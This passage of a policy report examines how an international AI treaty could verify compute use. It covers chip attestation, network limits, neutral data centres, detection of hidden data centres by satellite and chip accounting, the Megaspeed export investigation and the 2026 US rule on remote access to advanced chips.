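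The H100's version also did not work for jobs that use many chips together, though Nvidia has advertised that its next generation, Blackwell, supports such jobs in large clusters. Ansari cites an estimate that developing new monitoring functions for chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. Inspectors would still need a chip count, because attestation by one chip doesn't show what another chip was doing.

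### Limits on connections

The least revealing method is for inspectors to restrict the wiring so that chips can communicate quickly within a fixed group but only slowly with other groups. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips compute. One proposal limits traffic outside a group to less than one gigabyte a second.

A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a second, sending a full set of changes to another group would take 200 seconds. If the groups had to stop to do this after every ten seconds of computing, training would take 21 times as long. But developers have found ways to train models with much less communication. The groups that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If groups exchanged updates that rarely, the limit would lengthen training by only about 9 percent.

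Ansari reports that companies have trained models this way across continents, with up to 10 billion weights, though nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced training. Nobody has published a speed limit that would stop the largest runs and still allow ordinary scientific computing. Ansari rates restrictions on external wiring as feasible in the near term but restrictions built into chips as speculative. The Oxford researchers think such limits could make large runs slower and more expensive but probably couldn't prevent them.

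### A data centre that both sides have checked

Re-running work and checking recorded traffic both require a safe place for the secret files. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides would help build, inspect and guard. The operator would send its files there in encrypted form. The other side would send its tests, which it could also keep secret so the operator could not prepare for them. The computers would confirm the files matched the earlier commitments, run the tests, release only an agreed answer to inspectors, as with information barriers for warheads, and then delete the files.

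The two sides could also have equipment at the operator's site encrypt each finished model with one key from each side. The operator could not use the model until it had passed the tests and the other side had released its key. This would give the operator a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly, but it would also let a rival government hold up a very expensive product.

If the tests gave an unclear result, a human assessor could examine the files inside the building and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Unlike a computer, whose memory can be wiped, the assessor would remember what was in the files, so the Oxford researchers suggest that assessors might have to avoid working for governments or AI companies for some years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

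The Oxford researchers say construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. They believe no civilian AI data centre can yet withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and a building holding two rivals' secrets would be an obvious target.

### Six layers

No single method has to be perfect if inspectors use several with different weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

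- security features inside chips, including attestation;
- recorders on the network;
- sensors, such as power meters, used together with re-runs of declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The authors based the design on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and released it as a working paper before formal peer review. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own.

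A hidden function in the chips could make them falsely report that they are answering users' questions. A power meter from a different supplier might show that they are doing more work than the operator declared. The meter could not identify the extra work, but recorded traffic might show that it was training. If the operator had also tampered with the recorder, an engineer might still report the deception.

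The layers can still fail together if they share a weakness. Network recorders and sensors both rely on trusted chips to analyse what they collect, so an operator who secretly controlled those chips could defeat both. Using separate groups of trusted chips would reduce this risk. The three layers that depend on people avoid this problem, but a government can threaten witnesses or choose loyal ones. A secret run on 100,000 chips would probably involve many people, but a few trusted engineers might manage one on 320.

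Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so they could start first. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### How close the strongest checks are

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Physical inspection is an exception, since it is ready now. Re-running training, attestation that could withstand a hostile government, and meters that count operations inside the chip all need more research. These ratings are Ansari's own judgements based on published work, and secret projects may be further along.

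Ansari expects the most important methods to take six to eight years or more, whereas the Oxford researchers think verification is possible within a few years. Much of the difference comes from where they would put the equipment. Ansari's estimate is for new functions inside chips, which would spread only as new chips replace old ones. The Oxford researchers rely mainly on devices outside the chips and on features that some chips already have. This avoids the longest delay, but their estimate is more optimistic than it looks because it depends on someone solving the security problems of the neutral data centre.

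Work on company audits has reached a similar conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. At the third, they continuously monitor the company and should detect a major undisclosed training run, but they assume their monitoring equipment works properly. At the fourth, they assume the company will use every opportunity to deceive them, as a government would have to assume about a rival.

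The fourth level is not yet attainable because it requires much more than permission to enter. Ansari says it combines short-notice inspections with attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Auditors could make short-notice visits today, but Brundage and colleagues also require records that nobody can secretly alter and several audit teams that do not rely on the same tools or people. In January 2026 they thought this level might be possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. By then, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

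### Can physical access replace the missing technology?

If inspectors can enter data centres now and the technology is years away, a government might decide to send more inspectors and do without it. This works for rules that inspectors can check with seals and regular visits, such as an order to keep surplus chips switched off.

Physical inspection doesn't work for chips that remain in use unless inspectors can also read the operator's programs and files. In principle, that access could be enough. Most of the missing technology is meant to hide secrets from inspectors, so inspectors allowed to read everything could do without much of it. Microsoft and Huawei offer limited precedents, having let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms. But an inspector at an AI data centre would also need to see the models, the data and perhaps military work, and would remember some of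 it afterwards.

Physical access can therefore replace the technology only if the operator accepts the loss of secrecy, which allies might do but the United States and China probably wouldn't. The technology still requires physical access, because inspectors have to see where the cables go before relying on a network recorder and check that nobody has tampered with the chips before relying on attestation.

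### Does more assurance lead to more demands?

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) raises a different objection, to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would be easier to accept than a limit, because both countries could continue to develop AI, but each new check might reveal something valuable. If one country withheld information to protect itself, the agreement's opponents in the other country could use the remaining doubt to demand further checks.

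Reports that look harmless on their own could reveal a lot in combination. The dates of a laboratory's attestations might show how often it runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could compare these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

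The best reply is that better checks need not give the other side more information. A neutral data centre could run a more thorough test and still release only a yes or no. Operators could send a report every Monday whether or not they had run anything, so the date would reveal nothing. The article recommends systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what the other side collected and kept. It calls the idea that this would work against a hostile state "conjecture", and nobody has yet proved it.

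Better evidence can also reduce demands, as better seismology did in the test-ban talks. But seismologists didn't need access to secret Soviet sites, whereas much of the evidence about AI training is inside the data centre. The objection is therefore stronger against methods that give inspectors a growing supply of raw data than against those that give one fixed answer. Negotiators could also agree at the start which checks the treaty allows and what counts as a serious breach, so that any demand for more checks would require a new negotiation.

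### Which restrictions would still matter

If these methods worked, inspectors could accept several restrictions that would ruin an ordinary visit.

| Restriction on inspectors | Effect if the methods work |
|---|---|
| They may not read code, data or weights | Little harm, if trusted chips can test the original files |
| They must give a week's notice | Little harm to records of past work, if the operator cannot alter them |
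| They must follow an escort past covered screens | Little harm, if they can reach any chip, cable or meter they choose |
| The operator chooses which pieces of work to re-run | Re-running becomes almost worthless |
| They may not enter one hall | They cannot account for the whole site |
| They may not examine a measuring device | They cannot rely on its readings |
| The operator repairs equipment without them | They cannot be sure the equipment is still what they checked |

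Even a small closed hall could break a low limit. If it held 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, those 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Inspectors might accept the closure if they could measure all the power entering the hall and confirm it was too little to run many chips. If the hall used a lot of power for secret but permitted work, they would need recorders or attestation inside it, and someone would have to check those devices.

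A measuring device poses a similar problem if only the operator has examined it. Over a month at the 100,000-chip site, a power meter that read 1 percent too low could hide about 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could install their own meter, or check the existing one by having the chips run a job of known size. The operator would want to examine the inspectors' meter too, in case it recorded enough detail to reveal secrets.

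AI chips often break, so repairs would be frequent. If 5 percent of the chips at the site failed each year, staff would replace about 14 a day. The Oxford researchers suggest having an inspector present for repairs, and say someone still needs to study how much this would slow the work. At a site of that size, inspectors would have to be there almost every day.

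## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

Inspectors can only check what chips are computing at data centres they know about. To find a hidden one, investigators can look for a building that uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. They can also start at the factories that make AI chips and try to account for every chip.

### How large a site has to be before it stands out

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that few other buildings have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this equipment becomes a weaker sign of a data centre as sites get smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers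 or large water-cooled chillers outside. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual in a satellite image.

The last two columns of this table use the same illustrative chip speed as before.

| Chips | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
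| 100,000 | Substation, power lines and a strong heat signature | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on hotels and supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months | 79 years |

Satellites are much more useful for verifying a high compute limit than a low one. A single site small enough to pass for a supermarket would need eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to perform 10^24.

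The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and nobody was trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. However, satellites detect signs of power use, not computing, and newer chips do more work per watt. If chips became twice as efficient, a 10-megawatt site could reach 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

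Electricity records can help because AI chips often run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run continuously. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. The government under suspicion may also own the electricity company, whereas nobody needs its permission to take satellite pictures.

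### Hiding a site on purpose

Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat each method. A government could build a data centre inside a power station to avoid drawing electricity from the public grid. It could also put the site underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. A government with such reactors might not need a power line.

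*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could technically hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that doing so would be very demanding, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. At the failure rate assumed earlier, staff would have to replace about 14 chips a day. Investigators would be most likely to detect the site during construction, since few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. An underground site would be far easier to maintain, and a government could disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering.

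At Dimona, too, the excavation was easier to see than the finished plant. An analyst who becomes suspicious of a hillside in 2030 can look at archived satellite pictures of it from 2027, though they may show only a large excavation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain.

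### Training at several small sites

These estimates are for single buildings. A violator could instead train one model across ten buildings, each holding 1,000 chips and looking like a hotel from above. If the sites exchanged updates as rarely as the groups that trained INTELLECT-1, they would lose little time and could together reach 10^24 FLOP in just over three days.

More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries. If investigators had a 90 percent chance of finding one site with 10,000 chips, but only a 5 percent chance of finding each of the ten small ones, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the small sites. Network connections and purchase records there might then lead them to the others. Splitting the run would therefore help the violator, but the chance of detection would be well above 5 percent, and the violator wouldn't need fewer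 chips.

### Accounting for chips

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC, which makes almost all the advanced processors, also dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators could compare these companies' records. If every chip needs six memory stacks and the memory makers have sold 6.6 million, a chipmaker that reports making a million chips has to account for the other 600,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 more chips.

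Records of chips already sold are less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unexplained after further work, and they treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That is still a high ceiling, since a million chips at the illustrative speed could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

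Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch had found the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Smuggled chips are even harder to locate. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the number is.

A material balance for chips would have to be extremely accurate. An error of 1 percent in 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, twice as many as the largest site in the table holds. The uranium balance at Dimona appeared to close to within 0.05 percent, but an error of that size would still leave about 10,000 chips unexplained.

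The balance should become more useful after an agreement begins, if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site. A hidden stock could then only shrink, because its owner could not replace failed chips. If 5 percent failed each year, 100,000 chips would become about 77,000 after five years. However, China makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign inspectors would need access to its factories as well. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

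### Other purchases and people who talk

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments check customs records for surges in AI hardware imports beyond what a region's declared data centres could use, and have banks report unusually large purchases. Orders for cooling and network equipment are weaker evidence, because ordinary data centres and many factories buy similar things. But a delivery of 10 megawatts of chillers to a warehouse would give an investigator a reason to look at it. A careful buyer could divide the orders among shell companies or use older chips that attract less attention.

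Building a large site also involves electricians, cooling engineers, hardware dealers and AI researchers. If each of 200 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting the site, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it is about 18 percent. The real chance could be much lower if most of them believed the site was legal.

Money can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But an engineer in a secret military project may have no safe way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews, so that every employee has a chance to talk to inspectors without having to approach them.

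### Chips compared with nuclear material

In some ways chips are easier to track than uranium. They come from a few factories, and many have serial numbers, whereas cans of uranium oxide look much alike. A violator also needs thousands of chips, while a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb.

But uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so inspectors can detect them through the wall of a container or find particles months after the rest is gone. A switched-off chip in a crate gives off no radiation or heat. If a workshop had held AI servers instead of centrifuges, inspectors who swabbed its walls after a renovation would have learned nothing about what the machines had done.

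The larger difference is that millions of chips have ordinary uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. An undeclared cluster may therefore belong to a university. The MIRI draft treaty avoids this problem by making any undeclared group of more than 16 H100s a violation, whatever the chips are used for. Inspectors would then need to show only that the chips existed, but many harmless owners would have to register.

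### American checks on exported chips

The closest existing practice is the end-use check, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is using sensitive American goods as promised. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for weapons and other defence goods. Its officials may check whether a buyer is genuine before they approve a sale, or between approval and shipment. After delivery, they may check whether the goods are where they should be.

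The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees AI chips and runs similar checks. Officers at American embassies and consulates do much of this work, and in the early 2020s there were about ten of them worldwide. They can visit only a small fraction of buyers, so they have to choose cases that already look suspicious.

In China, BIS arranges its visits through the Ministry of Commerce under an understanding reached in 2004, and Chinese officials accompany the American officer. The host government therefore knows which company the officer wants to see and can delay the visit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a deadline. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which often stops exports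 to it. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese entities from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

The 60-day deadline gave China a reason to admit the officers. But 60 days is slightly longer than the notice Israel had before the 1965 visit to Dimona, and servers are much easier to move than a plutonium plant. A company that had lent its chips to someone else could bring them back for the visit. Checking serial numbers would not expose this, because the serial numbers would match.

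In January 2026 the United States changed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include certifications from the exporter, testing in the United States before shipment, and checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote use. Most of these steps happen before the chips arrive. According to Mondaq, Congress has considered requiring exported chips to report their location. These reports would help between inspections if the owner could not disable them.

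### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, and committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It put chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Chinese companies could use them over the internet. American officials suspected that it was also sending chips on to China.

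The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. That September, American officials visited a data centre belonging to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the *New York Times*. The officials suspected that the chips were bound for China but had no firm proof. A new data centre still installing its servers would also have chips in boxes. The officials could have told the difference by recording the serial numbers, sealing the boxes and coming back a month later.

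In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments mentioned this check in a November 2026 statement, but it does not report what the agents found. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

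The authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026, more than two years after the investigation began. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports that they had not established any wrongdoing. Megaspeed has said that it complies fully with American rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of chips going to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own investigation.

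American officials had unusually good access in this case because the seller was an American company with sales records and Singapore's police helped with the check. But a visit to the company's premises in one country could not show where all its chips were in another, and a visit to a data centre could show only what was there that day.

Politics may also have delayed the response. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of putting off restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If so, the US government hesitated to act against a private company for much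 the same reason governments have hesitated to demand challenge inspections.

### The rule of November 2026

Even if every Megaspeed chip had stayed in Malaysia, a Chinese company could have trained a model on them without breaking any rule that was clearly in force. American law restricted where companies could send chips but had far fewer rules about who could rent them. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule on remote use, which BIS (2026) said would stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries.

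An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide computing above a certain threshold to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the illustrative speed, they would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26.

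Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as one. This addresses training at several sites, at least when one operator runs them. It is less clear how the rule would treat a customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connected them with its own software. The rule also applies if a data centre switches to restricted customers after receiving its chips. It took effect on 19 November and gave existing services 90 days to obtain a licence.

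The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will send chips elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that sales to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with some exceptions.

The system depends heavily on paperwork. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. A dishonest data centre could still supply a false customer list, and an exporter in another country would have trouble noticing this.

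A treaty could also attach consequences to refusing to provide information, but it would lack some of the leverage behind the American rule. A company that turns an American officer away from its data centre in Malaysia may lose its supply of Nvidia chips. The United States doesn't have to let Malaysian officers into its own data centres in return, and the Malaysian government may want to help catch the company. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be both inspector and suspect. China could not threaten to cut off America's supply of Nvidia chips, and the American threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips.

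### Inspections triggered by anomalies

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published a sketch of an inspectorate through the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The proposal came out of a two-day research event and is not a draft treaty. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary reports from companies. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and could also visit a site at a state's request or after the network found an anomaly. An anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

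The proposal does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be, and the right setting depends on the size of the hidden site. In these examples, a country has one hidden data centre, and the network detects it 80 percent of the time but also flags 1 percent of innocent sites. Inspectors may make 20 visits a year, as in the MIRI draft.

| What the network looks for | Innocent sites it has to check | False alarms | Chance that inspectors visit the hidden site |
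|---|---|---|---|
| Sites of 10 megawatts or more | 1,000 | 10 | 80 percent |
| Sites of 1 megawatt or more | 20,000 | 200 | 8 percent |

A second, independent check would help with the smaller sites. Investigators could compare each alarm with chip sales and satellite pictures. If this cleared 95 percent of the innocent sites but wrongly cleared the hidden one 20 percent of the time, about ten false alarms would remain. Inspectors could then visit all the remaining sites, and their chance of reaching the hidden one would rise to 64 percent. A violator would try to make both checks fail together, for example by using smuggled chips and its own generators.

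Much of the network's data would come from the governments it was monitoring. A state could edit its electricity records or keep a site off the grid, and a company that was hiding something would not report it voluntarily. Satellites are harder to influence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interfering with satellite surveillance and seven that forbid hiding things from it, all in agreements between two countries. They would like a treaty with many members to protect it too, which would be new.

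An automatic trigger also can't force a state to admit inspectors. If the state refuses, a person or committee has to decide how to respond, and a powerful state can pressure them as easily as it can pressure those deciding whether to request an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation of its procedures and presume that the state is hiding something more serious. The treaty could also suspend chip deliveries after a fixed number of days, as the Commerce Department's deadlines do for individual companies, but that threat would be weak against the United States or China.

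A state could also delay an inspection instead of refusing it. Emptying a site with 1,000 chips means moving about 125 servers, which a few lorries could do in a night or two. At a site with 10,000 chips, the cooling towers and electrical equipment would still be there a week later, though the owner might say they were for a factory that had not opened yet. For small sites, inspectors would therefore need to guard the exits within hours of the alarm, and the state would have to allow this before anyone had shown that the alarm was genuine.
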